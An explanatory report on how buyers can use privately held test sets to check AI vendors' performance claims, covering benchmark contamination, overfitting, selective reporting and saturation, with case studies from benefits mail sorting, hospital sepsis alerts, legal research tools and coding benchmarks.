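# Buyer-Held Private Test Sets as a Check on AI Vendors' Capability Claims

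## What a buyer-held private test set is

A buyer-held private test set is a collection of test cases that an organisation draws from its own work, keeps hidden from vendors, and uses to compare their AI products before buying one. The buyer runs every competing product on the same cases, marks the outputs against answers its own staff have agreed on, and checks the vendors' claims against the results. The buyer is the organisation that pays for and uses the product, the vendor sells it, and the developer made the underlying model. The vendor and the developer may be the same firm.

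Buyers hold private test sets because they doubt published scores. Esposito and Zhang (2026) observe in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that when a firm calls its model state of the art, it almost always means that the model came first on some published test. Developers know those tests well and can tune their systems to them. Buyers also need to know how a product will do on their own work, which is narrower than what a well-known test measures.

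Many purchasers do not even get a score they could look up. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions, including how well the product performs. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed sheets. Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. Other vendors gave figures such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. The sheets are voluntary, and competitors can read many of them, so a vendor might tell a serious customer more in private. But a purchaser who has only the sheet cannot tell which responses the 90% figure covers.

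A test before purchase also requires a product that already exists. *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, a note on purchasing in low- and middle-income countries from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, separates ready-made products from systems that a government hires a vendor to build. Only the ready-made products exist when vendors submit their bids.

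### The benefits office

Suppose a county benefits office wants a tool to sort claimants' letters into categories such as change of address, change of bank account, appeal against a decision, and report of a death. Clerks do this now. A vendor tells the office that its model scored 94 percent on a well-known test of language understanding, but the office wants to know how many of its own letters the model would put in the wrong category.

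The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already runs such a tool on about 25,000 scanned documents a day, giving ordinary letters one of nine labels. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, the official record of the system, the development tests used at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters. Two letters are almost no evidence of how well the tool handles real mail. The department partly made up for this later, when staff reviewed the tool's output by hand every day during a controlled launch. A county choosing between three vendors would want that kind of evidence before signing a contract.

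### Basic terms

A test item is one case given to the system, together with the answer or scoring guide used to mark it. In the benefits office, an item is one letter with its correct category, such as a letter in which a claimant writes "we're at my sister's now, please send everything there", labelled "change of address". Training data is the material a developer uses to build a model. For a large language model that includes much of the public web, and for a letter-sorting tool it might also include a few thousand letters from an earlier customer.

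A public benchmark is a published test on which developers report scores, and anyone can usually see its items. A familiar example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic and professional subjects. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a metric. The metric matters as much as the data, because two tools tested on the same 500 letters can rank differently depending on whether the office counts every mistake equally or counts a missed report of a death as ten misfiled addresses.

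Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because a developer who collects text from the web will also collect any tests posted there. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) reports that OpenAI found BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, too compromised to use. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination because many developers treat their training data as a trade secret. In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, take this as a sign of memorisation. The gap is wide, although twenty problems is a tiny sample and the newer ones may have been harder.

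Overfitting to a benchmark means making gains on a test that do not carry over to the work the test is meant to represent. It can happen even if no test items have leaked. For example, if nearly every appeal in a public collection of letters contains the word "appeal", a developer who keeps whatever changes raise the score will end up with a tool that relies on that word. The tool may then miss appeals from the county's claimants, who write "you have got this wrong" instead.

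A benchmark is saturated when scores are near the highest reached and no longer reliably distinguish the best systems. If five tools score between 96 and 97 percent on 200 letters, only two letters separate the first from the fifth, which is too small a difference for the office to base a choice on. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that keeping test sets private does little to prevent saturation.

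These faults need different remedies. Fresh letters that no developer has seen will expose a contaminated model. An overfitted model may still score too high on them if their writer followed the old pattern and put the word "appeal" in every appeal. A saturated test needs harder items, or many more of them.

### Who holds the items and who runs the system

Test arrangements differ in who keeps the test items and who operates the product during the test, which largely determines what each party can see.

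| Arrangement | Who holds the items | Who runs the system | What developers cannot see | What the buyer cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Anyone | Usually the developer | Nothing | How the developer ran the test, unless it publishes the details |
| Benchmark maker's hidden set | The maker | The maker, often through the developer's servers | The items before the first run; the answers throughout | The items and the answers |
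| Third party's sequestered test | The third party | The third party, on its own machines | The items and the answers throughout | The items, unless the buyer supplied them |
| Buyer's own set | The buyer | The buyer, or the vendor under the buyer's eye | The items before the first run; the answers throughout | How the developer trained the model |

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) traces the split between public and private benchmark items to ARC, a reasoning test that François Chollet published in 2019, and says public, semi-private and fully private tests now exist side by side. Makers withhold items so that developers cannot optimise for them directly. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) adds that developers can still optimise indirectly by submitting repeatedly, so it matters how often the maker replaces the items. As a purchaser, the county cannot open the hidden set to see whether anything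 in it looks like a claimant's letter. It also has to trust the maker, and Truong and colleagues point to the conflict of interest when one firm writes the test, runs it and sells services to the developers it ranks.

Both the maker's hidden set and the buyer's own can leak through the developer's servers. Most commercial models run on their owner's machines, and a tester reaches them through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that every test prompt therefore reaches the model's owner in plain text. The owner may promise not to keep the prompts, but the tester has to take that on trust. The reference answer, which qualified people have agreed is correct, stays with the tester. When the county runs 300 letters through a vendor's service, the vendor cannot have tuned its product to those letters beforehand, but it could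 have copies of all of them by that evening.

A sequestered test avoids this by having the third party install or receive the product and run it where the vendor cannot observe it. The US standards agency NIST (2026) has set up its new testing programme this way. The vendor must be willing to hand over its system, but many vendors sell only access to a service.

*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) uses the term "golden sample" for a test set that an independent evaluator alone holds and never releases, even after the evaluation. By this standard, returning scores also weakens secrecy, because a developer who sees enough of them can begin to infer what the items contain. A buyer's set no longer qualifies once it has passed through a vendor's API. This hardly matters for a single purchase, since the buyer already has its results, but it matters a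 good deal if the office plans to reuse the same letters when the contract comes up for renewal.

Secrecy also means that a losing bidder cannot inspect the letters and may suspect that the office chose them to favour another vendor. To limit this suspicion, Truong and colleagues argue for keeping a test's content private (the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules) but making its design public (what the test is supposed to measure, and the evidence that it does). The county could publish its list of categories and explain how it sampled the letters while keeping the letters themselves private.

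### Secrecy, relevance and independence

A buyer's own test set may offer three advantages over a vendor's published score, and people who recommend such sets tend to treat them as one. Secrecy means the vendor could not have tuned its product to the items. Relevance means the items resemble the buyer's work. Independence means the vendor neither chose the items nor reported the result.

US federal purchasing policy calls for this kind of test set. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, tells agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing a system after they buy it. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves. The vendor should have no access to that data, which should be as close as possible to what the system handles in use. An agency may instead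 let the vendor do the testing if the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough to verify. A separate provision on choosing between bidders tells agencies to test proposed products as far as practicable, but it does not repeat the conditions on the data.

A test can have some of these advantages without the others. If a county gives a vendor 300 real letters and asks for a report on how the product did, the test is relevant but neither secret nor independent. A benchmark maker's hidden set can be secret and independent but have little to do with benefits mail. NIST warns readers in its *FAQs* not to expect results from its sequestered tests to hold for new data and tasks. Licence terms can also rule out independent testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a licence that would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of the AI product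 it was about to buy. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found it only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. Random guessing would score about 50 percent if half the texts were AI-written. The FTC also alleged that the developer had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while Workado marketed the tool to people checking all sorts of text. An outside tester exposed the gap by using the right kind of text. The case is good evidence that relevance and independence together make a test more useful, but it doesn't show how much each contributed, and it provides no evidence that the test items had to be secret.

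A disappointing result on a buyer's own data calls for the same care. When a researcher writes new questions to match an old public test, the main difference is that the new questions are secret, so a lower score suggests contamination or tuning. The county's letters may differ from the public test in other ways too. If a product advertised at 94 percent scores 81 on them, the vendor may have tuned it to the public test, or the letters may just be harder, with bad handwriting and two requests on one page. The office can reasonably prefer another product because of that result, but it can't conclude from the score alone that the vendor cheated.

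The office is also paying for a model that will handle future letters well, but its test measures only how well the model handles the letters in the test set. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on one fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do across the larger population of similar items.

That distinction lets the county find out whether its test was worth running. Before the purchase, it records the vendors' published scores and each tool's score on 300 letters that no vendor has seen. Six months later, clerks sort a random sample of new letters by hand, and the county runs all the tools on that sample, including the ones it turned down. If the private scores predicted the later error rates and the ranking of the tools better than the published scores did, the private set was a sound check. If the published scores would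 have led the county to the same tool, or if the differences it first found between the tools have disappeared, the test did not improve its choice.

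## How far public benchmark scores can be trusted

The vendor that quoted 94 percent to the county benefits office may have reported its result honestly, but the score may still poorly predict how well the model handles the county's mail. Contamination, overfitting, and testing many versions but publishing only the best result can all raise a score above a model's real ability. On a saturated test, even an accurate score will not help the office choose between the leading products.

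Any inflation in the scores will mislead the office if it wants to know how many errors to expect. If it only wants to know which of three products is best, inflation does no harm as long as it raises all three scores equally. Xiao and Cheng (2026) argue in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* that most discussion of contamination fails to separate these two questions.

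### Test items in the training data

*CoEval* (2026) reports a small experiment on how far memorised questions can distort benchmark scores. The researchers further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny open model, until it had memorised 200 questions from a public science test. It scored 100 percent on those questions, while GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger commercial model from OpenAI, scored 84.5. On 100 fresh questions covering the same skills, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 and the memoriser 74. The small model had already done about 10 points worse on the fresh questions before the extra training, so memorisation accounts for about 16 points of its 26-point drop. Those 16 points were enough to rank the weaker model first on the public questions.

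A single copy of a test in a model's training data may do little to raise its score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes dozens of small language models that researchers trained from scratch on text containing from 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set for MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, though the largest had only 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than commercial models. A popular benchmark could plausibly reach 100 copies on the web, since people repost its questions in code repositories, course notes and blog posts.

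The effect of exposure on a score is hard to measure because the items a model has seen may also be the easier ones. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) addressed this problem by training two copies of each model. Singh generated 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary pairing between a code and a value that could not be worked out from the task, so a model that had never seen the pairing could only guess. Singh trained one copy on the pairings for half the tasks and the other copy on the rest, so every task had one score from a copy that had seen its answer and one from a copy that had not.

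The unexposed copies scored about 25 percent, which is what guessing would produce. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gain was almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, and when Singh renamed the data fields, it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points. If a buyer makes a private test by paraphrasing public questions, a model may still benefit from having seen the originals.

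The county can't infer from these figures how much leaks raise a typical vendor's score, because Singh repeated each training record 32 times and chose tasks that no model could solve by reasoning. A model that can already sort most letters correctly has less room to improve by training on them.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for leaks in four base models that developers had released. Base models have had their main training but have not yet been trained further to work as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, as testers normally do, but let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then produced more questions from the same test, in order, with the right answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options and the reference answer, and the item was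 nowhere in the prompt. They repeated this for 20 benchmarks and then recalculated each model's average with every leaked item marked wrong. HumanEval, in the table, is a set of short programming problems.

| Base model | Developer | Share of HumanEval reproduced | Average score over 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
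| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. It also reproduced 85 percent of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80 percent of GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). One of its HumanEval items contained a spelling mistake from the original.

Word-for-word copies like these are very strong evidence of a leak, except on WinoGrande. This language test consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model shown one sentence can write the other without having seen it. All four models reproduced 13 to 14 percent of the test, but the researchers do not treat those matches as leaks.

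The new ranking deserves less trust. Marking every leaked item wrong assumes that the model could not have solved any of them unaided, and the study's own figures suggest otherwise. ERNIE correctly answered about 92 percent of the GSM8K items it had reproduced and about 86 percent of those it had not. If the second group was new to the model, recall raised its score on the reproduced items by about six points, whereas the recalculation takes 74 points off its GSM8K score. But ERNIE may have seen items in the second group too, since a model can have seen an item without reproducing it. Its real average could lie almost anywhere between 68.6 and 85.2, a range that includes the other three models. The study shows that ERNIE's published lead means very little, but it does not show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

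Marking rules can also leak. The same researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on Terminal-Bench, where models carry out computing tasks and hidden tests check the results. On 9 of 63 tasks, it stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor did so on 1. When one task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. The individual cases are open to doubt, because a good musician might guess some of those ranges and a model judge counted the cases. But guessing alone would not easily explain the rise from 1 to 9.

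Weaker audits give larger and less reliable numbers. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8 percent of them online with their answers. They also reworded 100 other questions to refer to their subjects indirectly, and the average accuracy of six models fell by 7 points. With so few questions, chance could account for much of that drop, and GPT-4o scored 9 points higher on one set of reworded questions than on the originals. They estimated that leaks add about 4 points to MMLU scores by multiplying accuracy by the share of leaked questions and a fixed 0.4, not by measuring the effect.

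### Training on look-alike items

A developer can also write or buy thousands of practice items in the same format as a test and train a model on them. The model may get better at the underlying work, or it may only overfit to the test.

One way to check whether a model has overfitted to a public benchmark is to change the tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions from another project, MaxxBench, which had changed either the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8 percent of the original tasks and 62.5 percent of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder for anyone, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop. But a drop of 13 to 16 points matters to buyers whatever the cause, because they want a coding tool that can cope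 when a requirement changes.

Better evidence on the training itself comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. Visitors type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on varying amounts of data from the site and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions like those Arena visitors ask. The model won 23.5 percent of its comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of the training mix.

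Developers did not have equal access to this data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. Some of the gain may be real improvement, since many users ask the same sorts of questions as Arena visitors, but a county that needs to sort letters about benefits payments has little reason to pay for that improvement.

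### Reporting the best of many attempts

A developer can get an inflated score without any improper training by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Suppose it tests ten versions on 200 items each, and every version would get 80 percent right in the long run. By luck, some will score above 80 and some below. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score just over 84 percent on average. With 27 versions, the best will average nearly 86. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but the published score would still be too high.

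Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. The site let a few favoured companies do this without requiring them to publish every result. It also did not guarantee that the version in the public ranking was the one customers could use, which may be the more serious problem for a buyer. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models competed on the site, as they disclose. This gave them an interest in the outcome, but their count of Meta's versions does not depend on it.

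Developers can also choose the settings of a test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) raised the maximum length of an answer from 256 to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, because the standard limit cut some models off before they had finished their working. They also used the same prompt for every model, and warn that their scores may be lower than those of developers who picked the best prompt for their own model. Choosing a good prompt is not dishonest, and a vendor may use the same one in its product, but two published scores are comparable only if the developers ran the test in the same way.

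### Fresh copies of old tests

If a model's score depends heavily on leaked or look-alike items, it should fall on a new test of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built such a test, GSM1k, to match GSM8K. They asked people to write new arithmetic problems without help from a language model and kept 1,205.

The comparison only works if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so the team matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. They also tested the problems on people. When asked to pick the odd one out from four old problems and one new one, people were right 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. In a timed trial, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was if anything slightly easier.

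The models with the largest drops scored 8 percent lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Almost all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did better on the old test. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the problems. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed almost no gap. Their developers may have kept the old test out of the training data, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

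GSM1k dates from 2024 and tests school arithmetic, which is easy for today's leading models, so it can't show how they would do on a fresh copy of a harder test. But it shows that a model with an inflated score can still have real ability. Phi-2's score fell 6 percent on the new problems, yet it solved more than half of them.

Some developers check for contamination themselves. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small language model from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, describes a search of the training data for text that overlapped with benchmark items, either word for word or in meaning. Xpeng removed the overlapping items from each benchmark and rescored the model. On most benchmarks the score changed by no more than 2.5 points, and on several it rose slightly. Xpeng was checking its own work, and a model with 654 million parameters may gain less from leaks than a large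 one would. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, an outside study, found losses almost as small for two of its four base models, even after marking every leaked item wrong. Large inflation is therefore not universal, and a buyer who subtracts the same ten points from every vendor's score will be unfair to some of them.

Scores can fall on a new test even when nobody has cheated. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled pictures, built by following the original methods as closely as possible. Image-recognition models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10. But the models stayed in almost exactly the same order, and each point of progress on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If years of tuning to the old test had produced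 gains that didn't carry over to new pictures, the newest models should have lost the most. The researchers concluded instead that accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder.

### When rankings hold

Xiao and Cheng found the same pattern in language models. They used existing results for 47 models, none newer than 2024, on 3,691 items from four benchmarks, each in its original wording and in a paraphrase. The models' rankings on the originals and on the paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no model moved more than three places.

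A method that cannot detect contamination would also produce this result, so Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. On GSM8K, one of these models fell 17 places in the ranking when tested on the paraphrases, and another fell 10. Among the 47 ordinary models, only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed clear signs that the model had gained more than its rivals. In a simulation that gave half the models an unfair advantage, the ranking did not change much until the advantage reached about 16 points.

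Paraphrases are a doubtful control because exposure helped the models in LeakScale almost as much after the items were reworded. Xiao and Cheng's own check missed models that had been trained on the paraphrases, so they repeated the comparison with newly written items. This gave a correlation of 0.972 overall and 0.862 on HellaSwag, the benchmark where the order of the models changed most. The order held up well overall, but less perfectly than the headline figure suggests.

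Their conclusion depends on leaks being spread fairly evenly, which was not the case for the four base models from 2026. Marking leaked items wrong lowered one model's score by 1.3 points and another's by 16.6. Four models are too few to show how common such differences are now, but a buyer cannot easily tell whether a vendor's product is built on a model like Hy3 or one like ERNIE.

The high correlation is also less useful to a buyer than it looks, because the 47 models ranged from very weak to fairly strong, and almost any reasonable test would put most of them in roughly the right order. A county with a shortlist is usually choosing between close competitors, where a shift of three places could change which product ranks first. Published scores can help the office rule out a product that is 20 points behind the others on the same test, but they are a poor basis for choosing between products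 two points apart.

### Saturation

A saturated test also cannot separate close competitors. Akhtar and colleagues measured how common this problem is across 60 text-based benchmarks. They drew most of these from the reports that large developers publish with new models, selecting only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports. For each benchmark, they checked whether the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores was large compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

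Their saturation index, S, uses the first and fifth scores, s₁ and s₅, written as fractions, and the number of test items, n:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

SE is the uncertainty in the gap, and R is the gap divided by that uncertainty. As the gap grows, R rises from 0 and S falls from 1 towards 0. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2 percent and the fifth 98.2. The uncertainty is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high".

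| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, including 14 that were very high. The count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual calculation would divide by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. This treats the 500 problems in MATH-500 as if there were only 22. Counting all 500 would lower its index from 0.92 to about 0.14. When they tried the usual calculation on all the benchmarks, only 18 percent stayed in the same band, although the order from most to least saturated changed little.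 The one-point gap on MATH-500 is not statistically significant by the usual standard under either calculation.

A high index does not always mean that models have mastered a test. The top models on LiveBench were bunched at about 79 percent, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and the scores of a later generation may spread out again. Their definition of saturation also requires scores to be near the ceiling, but they take the best score so far as the ceiling, so the index does not distinguish stagnation from mastery.

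Age and size were the best predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. On its own, that difference could be due to chance, but age still mattered in a statistical model that included the other features. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because a larger n reduces the uncertainty in the formula and so lowers the index. Using more items is still sound advice, because a larger test can detect smaller differences. Citation counts made no clear difference once Akhtar and colleagues accounted for a benchmark's age.

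Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, have risen quickly. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with the help of tools. The use of tools makes the two scores less than fully comparable, but the rise over 22 months is still large. The low index in the table predates the 2026 score, which leaves at most 26 points to gain. A vendor's score on the test means little to a buyer who doesn't know its date and what rivals were scoring at the time.

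### Private tests and saturation

Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks saturate about as much as public ones. This is weak evidence against a county's plan to keep its letters secret, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy, a simple count would not have been convincing. With 29 saturated benchmarks among the 60, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about one time in 15.

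The private benchmarks in the study were also well known. Developers had tested many models on them, so even if they never saw the items, they could learn what kind of question to expect and tune to the repeated scores. By contrast, if a county tests three vendors on its own letters once, during a single purchase, the vendors have no time to adapt. The study included no test of this kind. Tests on companies' private code are closer to it than the study's benchmarks are.

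Keeping a test secret is unlikely to prevent every kind of saturation. If all three products sort 98 percent of the county's letters correctly, their scores will bunch at the top because the products are good at the job. Akhtar and colleagues point out that this kind of saturation is real progress. The office could then choose on price, provided the letters include enough cases where a mistake does serious harm, such as a report of a death.

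If all three products score about 70 percent, the office has learned that none of them is good enough to work without close checking, but not which is best. Keeping the letters secret will not help with that. The office would need to test more letters or look at which ones each product got wrong.

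## Whether tests on a buyer's own data change the picture

When the county tests three products on its own letters, the results could change its plans in two ways. All three products might score well below their vendors' figures, and the office might decide to keep sorting letters by hand. Or the products might rank differently than they do in their published scores, and the office would buy a different one. Many independent tests cover a single product, so they can reveal only the first kind of difference.

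### A hospital warning system

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, also sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually grade such models by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

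Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three outside studies, with a combined cohort of 922,754, and finds a much lower AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range across sites from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's reported range. The pooled result for Epic's readmission model was closer to the company's figure, at 0.70 compared with 0.73.

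*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the first version's poor results, including two that do not involve leaked test items. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a warning could count as correct even if it came too late to help. The other is that developers had compared the model's predictions with labels that were not based on clinical criteria for sepsis.

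In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. To compare the sites, they set the alarm at each one to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score at which the alarm catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
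|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, which was about right. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second scored higher at every site. A hospital choosing between the two versions would have made the same choice without a local test.

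The local results still matter for deciding whether to use the model and how to set it up. At least 74 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, and staff would have to deal with those false alarms. A hospital in Michigan's position that copied Emory's setting of 37 would also have missed more cases than it expected.

On Epic's advice, the researchers calculated the 60 percent figure without patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. In Michigan that removed 30 percent of sepsis cases, so an alarm that caught 60 percent of the rest caught only about 42 percent of the total. The hospitals had also switched the model on before the study began, so its alerts may have changed which patients doctors tested and treated. Wong and colleagues warn that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations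 were using the second version of the model, and more than 100 still had the first.

### Legal research tools and an AI detector

A buyer learns little from trying a product on real work unless someone scores the results. Lawyers have a strong reason to test AI products, since a false citation can embarrass them in court. Yet Ho and colleagues describe a leading US law firm that spent more than a year trying out a custom legal assistant, reportedly without rigorously measuring what it gained.

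*Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024 by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and rival products from Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. LexisNexis had advertised linked legal citations free of hallucinations, meaning invented material. The researchers checked the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17 percent of the questions; Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, on about 33 percent; and GPT-4, working without a legal database, on about 43 percent.

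The study measured something different from what LexisNexis advertised. A citation can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer, so LexisNexis could keep its narrow promise about links while its product still misled a lawyer. The researchers also included questions built on false premises, which a firm's own lawyers might rarely ask, so a firm may see different error rates. But the gap between the two companies' products is too large to be explained by chance on 200 questions, and it could have changed which one a firm bought. Both companies have since released newer products, so the study no longer shows whose product is better.

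The gap between the claim and the outside test was much larger in the FTC's case against Workado, which claimed 98 percent accuracy for its AI-text detector when the test found 53 percent. That gap is enough to decide against buying the detector, but it doesn't show whether a rival's would do better. In August 2025 the FTC finalised an order that bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence but does not require it to improve the detector.

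### Public and private code

SWE-bench Pro allows a more direct comparison, because the same organisation tests several models on both public and private tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 programming tasks that their employer, Scale AI, assembled. Of these, 731 are public and come from 11 open-source projects, while 276 come from 18 private codebases that Scale obtained from start-ups. For each task, a model gets the existing code and a description of a fault or a new feature. It then writes a change, and passes if the change satisfies a set of tests.

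The table shows the first and newest results for the top four models on the private set. The newest public scores come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, copied the private scores from Scale's other leaderboard in September 2026.

| Model | Year of results | Public code, % solved | Private code, % solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
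| GPT-5 | 2025 | 23.3 | 14.9 | −8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7 | 17.8 | −4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6 | 9.1 | −8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 13.5 | 10.1 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9 | 3.6 | −1.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5 | 51.5 | −10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1 | 43.4 | −15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0 | 44.7 | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9 | 47.1 | −4.8 |

All nine models scored lower on the private code than on the public test. A start-up that expected the public scores to hold for its own software would have overestimated every model.

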